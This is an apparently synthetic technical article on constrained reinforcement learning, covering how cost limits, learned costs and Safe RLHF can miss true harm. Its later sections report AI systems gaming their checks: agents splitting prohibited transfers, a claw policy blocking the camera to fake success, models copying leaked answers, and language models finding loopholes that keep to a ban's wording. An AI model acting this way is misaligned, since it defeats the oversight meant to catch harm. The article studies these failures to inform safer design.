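# Misspecified and learned cost functions in constrained reinforcement learning

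## Constrained reinforcement learning and the gap between cost and harm

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate number, the cost, and caps how much of it the agent may accumulate. For example, a warehouse robot might receive reward for each parcel it delivers and incur cost for each collision, with a cap on collisions per shift. The usual reason for the cap is safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models among the promising uses.

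Constrained reinforcement learning caps the cost, but people care about harm. A robot that handles parcels can keep its collision count under the cap while crushing their contents. Whether a person chooses what the cost counts or a learning algorithm estimates it from data, the cost can leave out harm that matters.

### The constrained problem

The standard model of an RL task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t, the agent is in a state s, which describes everything about its situation that affects what happens next, and it picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives the reward r(s, a). The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ. With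 γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost c(s, a) for each state and action, and a cost limit b. The problem becomes:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

Both expectations average over randomness in the environment and the policy. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show how the framework works.

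Suppose an agent makes a single decision between a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1 and a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit b on expected cost is 0.25. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p. The best policy therefore sets p = 0.25, which uses the full cost limit because a lower p would give less reward. This policy has to be random, since always taking the safe action gives no reward and always taking the risky one exceeds the limit. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that with M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a non-random policy would use. Here, one constraint adds exactly one action.

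With many states the arithmetic gets tangled, because an action taken now changes which states come up later. The occupancy measure gets rid of the tangle. It is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. Expected total reward is then Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) divided by (1 − γ), and expected total cost has the same form with c in place of r. Not every set of shares is achievable, since an agent can't spend time in a state it never reaches. The share of time spent in each state must equal the contribution from starting there plus the discounted flow into it from all state-action pairs. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives these balance conditions as linear equations. The objective and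 the cost limit are also linear in μ, so the CMDP is a linear program, which standard software can solve. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total share of time in state s recovers the policy.

### Putting a price on cost

The linear program needs a known model of the environment and a manageable number of states, and a robot with continuous joint angles offers neither. The usual alternative is to replace the cap on cost with a penalty. The agent maximises the expected total of r − λc, where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of cost. For a fixed λ this is an ordinary MDP with a modified reward, so any RL algorithm can work on it. Most methods find the right λ by feedback, raising it when the agent's cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

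Adding λb to the penalised total offsets the penalty on costs up to the limit b. Any policy within the limit then scores at least its plain reward, so for every λ the best penalised score is an upper bound on the best constrained reward. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this bound. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the lowest bound equals the constrained optimum if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below b. The result isn't obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy. The only convexity their proof needs is that of the set of achievable occupancy measures, where a weighted mixture of two achievable measures is also achievable. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual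 methods* (2022) calls Slater's condition mild because designers usually know of a policy that satisfies it.

In the two-action example, always playing safe satisfies Slater's condition, since its cost of 0 is strictly below the limit of 0.25. The penalised score is p − λp + 0.25λ. If λ is below 1, the agent should always take the risk, for a score of 1 − 0.75λ. If λ is above 1, it should never take it, for a score of 0.25λ. The best achievable score is lowest at λ = 1, where it is 0.25, the same as the constrained optimum.

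So the values agree, but the policies can differ. At λ = 1 the risky action is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the safe one, so the agent is indifferent and p = 1 scores as well as p = 0.25. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state the general result: the constrained solutions always lie among the maximisers of the penalised reward, but they need not be the only ones. (A strictly convex regulariser, such as a small bonus for randomness, removes the ambiguity.) Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a less artificial example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time monitoring each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base. No fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that the agent learns to do this. Their solution is to keep adjusting λ while the agent is running and to let the policy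 depend on its current value. This works in the two-action example because each risky choice exceeds the limit by 0.75 and raises λ, while each safe choice falls 0.25 below the limit and lowers it. λ stays near 1, and the agent settles into about one risky choice for every three safe ones.

### Hard and soft limits

A limit of 0.25 on an expected cost forbids very little outright. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard when the limit equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, commonly zero, and soft when the limit is higher. Under a soft constraint some runs may cost far more than b so long as others cost less and the average stays within it. An accident with cost 100 and probability 0.0025 contributes 0.25, and so fits the limit in the example. With non-negative costs, a hard limit of zero also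 fails Slater's condition, because no policy can cost less than nothing. (The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the two problems may still agree.)

Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, ranging from a cap on expected total cost, the most popular, to a cap that must hold with probability 1 at every step. Some of these formulations are related. For example, if c is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the undiscounted expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps, and the probability of ever being unsafe can't exceed that number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, uses a similar relation. Over a run of T + 1 steps, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and sets the limit at zero. Without discounting, any policy that meets this limit has at most probability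 δ of ever becoming unsafe. The converse doesn't hold, because a policy that rarely becomes unsafe but then stays unsafe for a long time can meet the probability limit and still break the expected-cost one.

### Why separate safety from reward?

CMDPs began as an engineering tool. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference, and its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Capping the delay is much easier than saying how many milliseconds of delay one more data packet is worth. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) extends this point to RL in general, where problems are more often than not easiest to specify with several objectives.

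Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to neural networks in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. At each update their algorithm, CPO, considers only policies close to the current one, approximates reward and cost in that neighbourhood, and takes the best step whose predicted cost stays within the limit. They tested it on simulated robots, some of which earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred cost outside a safe zone narrower than the circle. In the simplest environments the cost settled almost exactly at the limit, as the two-action example would suggest. They also tried fixed penalties. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, a four-legged robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn reward. Any workable penalty lay somewhere between the two, but they could not have inferred its value from the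 safety requirement.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei turned this into a general argument for constraints. They argued that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will satisfy a given safety requirement, and that a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not keep the agent safe during it. They added that safety requirements tend to saturate. Past some point, reducing cost further no longer makes a system usefully safer, and a limit on cost reflects this while a penalty does not. They also conjectured, without offering an experiment, that costs would transfer between tasks better than rewards do, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building.

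The case for constraints has critics, and even a paper that supports it, *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025), grants that fixed penalties keep training simple and often work well enough. It also grants that some quantities, including proxies, have no clear threshold, which is a difficulty when the cost is a proxy for harm. Limits are also hard to enforce. Ray and colleagues ran several algorithms on 18 simulated robot environments and scaled the results so that PPO, a standard algorithm with no constraint, scored 1 on both reward and violation of the limit. CPO kept 0.78 of the reward but left 0.59 of the violation. PPO with an adaptive λ cut the violation to about 0.03 but kept only 0.24 of the reward. Despite these problems, the safe-RL chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still covers CMDPs, Lagrangian relaxation and CPO.

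### Measured cost and true harm

Ray and colleagues also considered a deeper objection, that constraints may only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function, since a designer can get either one wrong. As they pointed out in reply, methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, but a learned cost is still an estimate.

The designers want the expected total of the true harm h to stay under b, but the algorithm enforces that limit on the measured cost c. The zero duality gap result and CPO's bound on overshoot apply only to c.

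The environments that Ray and colleagues used, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), show how easily cost and harm diverge. By default, the cost is 1 when the robot does anything on a list of unsafe actions and 0 otherwise. In one navigation task, the robot must avoid hazardous patches of floor, and the scene also contains a vase, which represents a fragile object. Hitting the vase adds no cost because the designers deliberately left it off the list, in a simulation where nothing breaks. In a real building, a robot with the same cost function could break vases and still have a total cost of zero, as long as it avoided the listed actions.

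A cost function can count the right events but give them the wrong weights. Suppose the risky action in the two-action example causes 3 units of harm, but c assigns it a cost of 1. The agent still takes it a quarter of the time, so measured cost is still 0.25, but expected harm is 0.75, three times the limit. An agent whose measured cost is already at the limit has no margin for this kind of error.

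Designers may write cost functions by hand, as in Safety Gym, or train a model on human judgements of which behaviour is harmful, as some developers do for language models. They may also infer the cost from demonstrations by working out what an expert was avoiding. This third approach grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A well-known difficulty with IRL is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything an expert does. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) usually treats the reward as known and infers the constraint.

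Whatever its source, the cost is subject to Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) explains that a learned reward tracks the real objective well on the kind of behaviour used to build it, but strong optimisation pushes the agent towards behaviour that was rare or absent there. In constrained reinforcement learning, this push comes mainly from the reward. The agent gains from any behaviour that earns high reward and has a low measured cost, and harm affects the optimisation only where c measures it.

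## How an agent within its cost limit reaches unmeasured harm

Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver its parcels by three routes. Route A crosses a busy aisle, where the robot sometimes bumps into things and a sensor counts the collisions. Route B goes over a rough ramp that jolts the parcels and breaks their contents, which no sensor records. Route C is the long way round, slow and harmless. The averages per trip are:

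| Route | Reward (r) | Measured cost (c) | True harm (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, busy aisle | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B, rough ramp | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| C, long way round | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With no limit, the robot always takes A, for a reward of 10 and a harm of 1. If the designers cap expected measured cost at 0.1, the robot can take A on at most a tenth of its trips. It takes B on the rest because B has a higher reward than C. Its reward is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, its measured cost is exactly 0.1, and its harm is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9, almost double the harm with no limit. If the designers could cap harm itself at 0.1, the robot would take A on a tenth of its trips and C on the rest, for a reward of 5.5.

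A stricter limit increases the harm. For any limit b between 0 and 1, the robot takes A with probability b and B otherwise, so its harm is b + 2(1 − b) = 2 − b, which rises to 2 as the limit falls to zero. The designers see a good result, because a limit of 0.1 cuts measured cost by 90% and reward by only 9%. The Lagrange multiplier is just as misleading. At λ = 1, A is worth 10 − 1 = 9, the same as B, so safety seems to require giving up little reward. If the designers could penalise h instead, the right multiplier would be 5, which makes A and C both worth 5 and B worth 9 − 10 = −1.

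A cost limit only rules out some policies. The agent then takes the most rewarding policy that remains, and total harm rises or falls depending on how harmful that policy is. If B did 0.5 units of harm instead of 2, the same limit would reduce total harm from 1 to 0.55. The robot's behaviour, reward and measured cost would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart without measuring the harm.

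### The nearest unblocked strategy

If an objective ranks X highest and designers add a penalty that covers X, the new best option may be X′, the option most similar to X that the penalty doesn't cover. This problem is named after *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. There is some reason to expect X′ to be harmful too, since whatever made X rewarding often makes similar behaviour rewarding.

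Yudkowsky describes an AI whose objective is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for that, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise all the prohibited drugs, and it starts inventing a drug that isn't on the list. They penalise giving people any psychoactive drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin to the public. After a patch, the AI's behaviour may look fine until it becomes capable enough to find the next option just outside the penalty, so good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch covers everything.

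Yudkowsky gives three preconditions. First, the system has to be searching for options that meet some criterion, so that it can find another when one is blocked. Second, the domain has to be so rich that nobody can be sure of having described every option similar to the blocked one. Noughts and crosses isn't that rich, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent to it. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Chess programs don't need endless patches, because the rules define a win exactly. Constrained RL always meets the first condition, since training is a search for reward. A robot in a building full of people and fragile objects probably meets the other two. The three-route example doesn't meet the second, because its designers could have inspected every route.

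Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, agreed with most of this in a comment under the article but doubted that it would matter. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximises something while relying on an ad hoc penalty to rule out bad solutions, because that "looks totally doomed". A CMDP with a handwritten cost resembles that design, and engineers do use such CMDPs, though for much weaker systems than Christiano had in mind. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich set of options.

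In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong wrote the patches as constraints. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its designers forbid it to break white vases, and next time it breaks a blue one. Armstrong suggested that the robot should instead learn the general rule behind the patches. One commenter replied that no competent engineer would write such narrow patches. Another argued that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". But the simplest rule can also be wrong. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that the goal is to get the button pressed.

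The nearest unblocked strategy can also be a better-hidden version of the old one. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argued that when supervisors penalise the misbehaviour they catch, they also teach a policy which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. It then becomes hard to tell whether a later policy behaves better or only misbehaves more subtly. They offered this prediction about more capable systems as a hypothesis.

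### What happens to everything the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about a similar worry. In its model, the world has L attributes that people want more of. The model represents limited resources by requiring a function that strictly increases in every attribute to stay at or below zero. Each attribute also has a floor, its lowest possible value. The robot's objective depends on only some of the attributes and increases in each of those. The robot keeps changing the world until the objective reaches, or approaches, its best feasible value.

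The first result is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its floor. If a missing attribute ended above its floor, lowering it slightly would free resources that the robot could use to raise an attribute the objective includes. The objective would then rise, so the process couldn't have converged.

The second result adds the assumption that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set.) Optimising the incomplete objective then reduces people's utility to any given level if the floor of some missing attribute is low enough, though a higher floor might be tolerable. The assumption is necessary, because without it some incomplete objective avoids this outcome. It holds if each attribute has diminishing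 returns and some technical conditions are met.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1.

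The theorem is about objectives, but its short proof also applies to an agent with a cost limit. Suppose the designers set minimum levels for some of the missing attributes. The robot can still lower any attribute left out of both the objective and the constraints and use the resources elsewhere, so those attributes end at their lowest possible values. The attributes with required minimums end exactly at those minimums. In the recommender example, requiring at least 5 units of diversity uses 25 of the 100 units of resources, which leaves enough for 6.12 units each of revenue and engagement. Utility rises from 14.1 to 17.2, but community well-being stays at zero.

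So an incomplete constraint helps in the recommender, although it did damage in the three-route example. The unconstrained recommender had already depleted everything its objective left out, so the constraint couldn't make well-being any worse. The robot had no reason to damage parcels until the cost limit ruled out its most rewarding route.

Other parts of the theorem carry over less well. The loss is unbounded only because the floors can be arbitrarily low. In a CMDP where harm is at most h_max per step, total discounted harm can't exceed h_max/(1 − γ). The model also assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources, which is often false. A robot that drives more slowly may hit fewer people and also jolt its parcels less. Where measured and unmeasured harm fall together like this, constraining an incomplete cost also reduces the harm it leaves out.

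### Five errors in a cost function

An objective can be wrong in ways other than leaving something out. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three types of error. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but weights them wrongly. An ontological error uses the wrong quantity to capture a concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. Researchers still cite this taxonomy, for instance in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

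Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards for four tasks in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward. For five of the nine, larger networks achieved less true reward, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at some size. The five were one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. These counts are too small to rank the three types of error, and the networks were tiny by today's standards.

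In one traffic task, the network controlled cars joining a motorway. The true objective was short commutes and smooth driving, but the proxy rewarded average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars into the traffic. Larger, more capable networks stopped them on the slip road so that the far more numerous cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the cars on the slip road were stuck. Testing the correlation between proxy and true reward would have given little warning, because in most of the tasks it was strongly positive even when the agent was exploiting the difference between the two.

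The same errors can occur in a cost, and five are worth distinguishing because they call for different repairs. The first is a missing term, such as the parcel damage on route B. The political cost of restrictions was also missing in one of the pandemic tasks, an omission Pan and colleagues classed as ontological. Without that term, a larger network imposed restrictions before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but risked public unrest. Tightening the limit doesn't repair a missing term, as the three-route example showed.

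Wrong weights are easy to fix if c understates every harm by the same factor, because the designers can tighten b by that factor. If c understates some harms more than others, the agent shifts towards the harms it understates most. Giving route B a cost of 0.05 instead of 0 would include the parcel damage in c, but the robot would still take B on about 95% of its trips.

A cost has too narrow a scope if it covers only some of the places or times where harm occurs. A city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets. The scope can also be too narrow in time. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents split a prohibited transfer into several permitted ones, although nobody had told them to evade the rule. Checking each transfer separately misses the total, which a cumulative cost proportional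 to the amount would catch.

A cost may also depend on a sensor reading instead of the state of the world. The agent can then change the reading without reducing the harm. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy trained from human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned instead to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it looked as if the claw was holding the ball.

Finally, an average can hide rare disasters even if c measures them perfectly, as with the accident of cost 100 that fitted within a soft limit of 0.25. Averaging over training runs causes a similar problem. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports experiments on a simulated running robot with a cost limit of 5. With one method of adjusting the penalty, the average cost over three training runs was 4.0, but one run ended above the limit. A developer who trains only once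 may therefore get an agent that exceeds the limit.

### How accurate a cost has to be

No cost function will match harm perfectly, so designers need to know how close the match has to be. For rewards, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a strict standard. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, they are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

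"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher than another while being worth less. But this proxy can still rank a worse option higher once the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5, and otherwise cleaning nothing, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5, whereas always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1.

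Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is indifferent among all policies. This is because expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward function has one direction in which it increases fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The result also holds for nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because small changes in every direction are still possible. However, for any finite set of policies that don't all have the same occupancy measure, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither indifferent nor equivalent to the true reward.

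They acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts any pair of policies against the proxy, including policies that training would never find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and others, under which a proxy is hackable if optimising it gives less true reward than some reference policy. The three-route constraint fails the equivalent test for costs, because harm rises from 1 under the unconstrained policy, used as the reference, to 1.9 under the constrained one.

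Skalse and colleagues named constrained RL as one possible alternative to reward optimisation. It does allow a weaker condition, because c and h don't have to rank policies in the same way. It is enough that c doesn't understate harm by much. Suppose that c(s, a) ≥ h(s, a) − ε in every state and for every action. Then harm is at most c + ε at each step, and adding up the discounted steps gives:

E[ Σ γᵗ h(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] + ε Σ γᵗ ≤ b + ε/(1 − γ)

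The condition is one-sided because a cost that overstates harm can't break this bound, though it may reduce reward unnecessarily or even leave no policy within the limit.

The extra term can be large even when ε is small. If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it adds 1 to the permitted harm. With a limit of 0.25, true harm could reach 1.25, five times what the designers intended. Lowering the limit on c by 1 to compensate would make it −0.75, which no policy can meet if costs are never negative. Keeping the extra term to 0.125, half the original limit, would require an ε of at most 0.00125. The designers can't learn ε from c alone, so they need an independent upper bound on the harm in every state the agent might reach.

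The bound assumes the worst error everywhere. The actual gap between total harm and total measured cost is the average of h − c, weighted by the agent's occupancy measure, divided by (1 − γ). An average over test data can be very different, because training moves the agent towards behaviour with high reward and low measured cost. In the three-route example the errors are 0, 2 and 0, an average of 0.67 over the routes. But the constrained robot takes B nine times out of ten, so its own average error is 1.8. Added to the measured cost of 0.1, that gives the harm of 1.9. (With only one step, there is no discounting.)

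*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* proves a related bound for agents that train inside a learned model of their environment. Let ε be the largest average error of the predicted cost at any step and δ that of the predicted next state, both over the states that the real system visits. The real and predicted total costs then differ by at most:

ε/(1 − γ) + γ c_max δ/(1 − γ)²

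Here c_max is the width of the range of possible costs. With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, a δ of 0.001 adds 9.9. The agents in the paper look only 14 steps ahead, which keeps the sums much smaller. An average error also doesn't show how the error is distributed. If a harm of 100 occurs in one step out of 10,000, a cost model that always predicts zero would have an average error of 0.01 and miss the harm completely.

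### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built an environment where the cost can be exactly right. A robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with dirt in four cells and a bin in another. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of cells that a cheap sensor reads as clean, including covered ones, which starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of units the robot delivers to the bin, up to four.

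Osei first compared two handwritten policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt it reached and averaged a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The other delivered dirt to the bin and averaged nearly the same proxy reward, 23.9, but a true reward of 3.6.

Osei then trained a neural network on the proxy for 500 episodes of 40 steps, with an extra signal that guided the robot towards dirt, and towards the bin when it was carrying some. In its final test, the network covered two cells and delivered nothing, earning a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0.

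For the second agent, Osei defined a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Training subtracted twice this cost from the reward, which is a fixed penalty rather than a cost limit, despite the paper's title. After 800 episodes the agent again reached a proxy reward of 23, but it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units.

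The paper's main theoretical claim is that, in every episode, the change in proxy reward equals the true reward plus the total cost. Covering a unit of dirt, or picking one up and never delivering it, adds 1 to both the proxy and the cost. Delivering a unit adds 1 to the proxy at pickup and 1 to the true reward at the bin. Dirt left on the floor changes none of the three. If training enforced a hard cap of K on the cost, the true reward would therefore be at least the change in proxy minus K in every episode, not just on average. Osei did not train an agent with such a cap. If harm is defined as the part of the proxy gain that reflects no real cleaning, the cost measures it exactly, so ε in the previous bound is zero.

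The identity holds because Osei knew every way to fool the sensor, and wrote the cost after the first agent had exploited the gap. If the robot could also block the sensor, doing so would raise the proxy without changing the true reward or the cost, so the identity would fail, as would the guarantee that depends on it. A cap on the cost would then push the agent towards blocking the sensor, just as the limit on collisions pushed the warehouse robot towards route B.

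Even for the known exploits, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cost. The second agent trained for 300 more episodes than the first, and half of each of its training batches came from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning. The first agent apparently had no such demonstrations. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the second agent's true reward fell back towards that of the first. Both agents trained and ran on a single layout, and the comparison uses one final test of each.

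Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. A proxy reward that starts at 20 and ends at 23 has changed by 3, but Osei gives the first agent's change as 2. If that agent also ended the episode carrying dirt, the change and the cost would both be 3, and the identity would still hold. The second agent's figures are consistent, with a change of 3, a true reward of 2 and a cost of 1. But this agent covered nothing, so a cost of 1 means it ended the episode with one undelivered unit, although the paper describes its policy as free of abandonment.

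### When the patches keep coming

A direct test of the three-route problem would cap one harm and separately track another that the cap leaves out. The closest recent experiments instead ban or penalise exploits as they appear. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) did this in 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations, such as airline ticket terms and drug patent rules, as they stood before regulators closed some loopholes. A language model proposed strategies, and a simulator scored the results. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the experimenters added a rule against it, and strategies that broke a rule earned nothing. The rules were in effect a hard constraint that gained a new term after every exploit.

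The trained model rediscovered 61% of the fixes that regulators had made or reformers had proposed, although the instructions never mentioned loopholes. The same model found 43% when it was prompted repeatedly with the growing list of bans but not trained. In five of the systems, Liu and colleagues continued for 100 rounds instead of 10, and new loopholes kept appearing to the end. Some later strategies used the same mechanism as a banned one while complying with the wording of the ban. The highest scores mostly came early, however, so the bans may have lowered the scores available from loopholes even though they didn't stop the search.

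Harsher penalties made little difference. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole at higher factors, but even at 20 it found most of the loopholes. This would be expected if the model was mainly finding strategies that the penalties didn't cover. Language models also ran the simulations and did the judging in this study. The judge agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled cases. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage.

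Similar problems now come up in the routine training of language models. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates agents that exploit a flawed reward from agents that exploit constraints their designers left implicit, though it calls the boundary fuzzy. Coding tasks often have implicit constraints, because developers expect a model to solve the problem without looking up the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which models copied leaked solutions in 12% of all attempts on one set of tasks, and in 43% of the attempts that earned reward. The developers then removed the leaks they had identified. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers had a separate AI agent look for exploits, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until it found no more. That is better than waiting for exploits to turn up in training, but a stronger model might still find one that the agent missed.

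Penalties on known hacks can also work well. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a reward-hacking testbed, training subtracted a fixed amount whenever it detected a hack. True reward recovered and kept improving. The testbed measures true reward separately, so the model can't simply have moved on to hacks that escaped detection. Solving the problem was apparently its nearest unblocked strategy. The effect also carried over to other tests. For one model, larger penalties reduced the hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one coding benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

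## Costs learned from human judgements and estimates that come out too low

A rule or penalty written for one exploit covers only the behaviour its author had in mind. A cost learned from people's judgements might cover more, because a model trained on thousands of judged examples can score behaviour that nobody wrote a rule for. The model can also score that behaviour wrongly, and if it scores harmful behaviour too low, a policy can cause harm while staying within the cost limit.

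### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models. People compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and RL then trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. Each response usually counts as a single action, so there is no discounting.

A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two and treated harmfulness as a cost. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They also ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained a reward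 model r(x, y) on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model c(x, y) on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, where x is the prompt and y the response.

Both models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns comparisons into scores. For costs, the formula is:

P(people judge y more harmful than y′) = σ(c(x, y) − c(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the two costs are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the cost of y is 2 higher than the cost of y′, the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts the cost model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

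The formula depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to the cost of every response would leave all the probabilities unchanged. But a cost limit is meaningless unless zero is fixed somewhere, and this is the job of the safety labels. Let y⁺ be the more harmful response in a pair and y⁻ the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Training minimises the average over all pairs of:

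−log σ(c(y⁺) − c(y⁻)) − log σ(s⁺ c(y⁺)) − log σ(s⁻ c(y⁻))

The first term is small when the cost model ranks the pair correctly. The other two are small when the model gives unsafe responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs. In effect, these two terms compare each response with an imaginary zero-cost response on the border between safe and unsafe.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. RL methods can't easily enforce that, so they settled for a limit on the average:

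maximise E[r(x, y)]  subject to  E[c(x, y)] ≤ −d

Here d is an adjustable margin, and training raises or lowers the multiplier λ in the usual way. Safe responses have negative costs, so they can offset the positive costs of harmful ones in the average. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which meets the limit when d = 0 even though one response is very harmful. If costs were never negative, safe responses could not offset harmful ones in this way.

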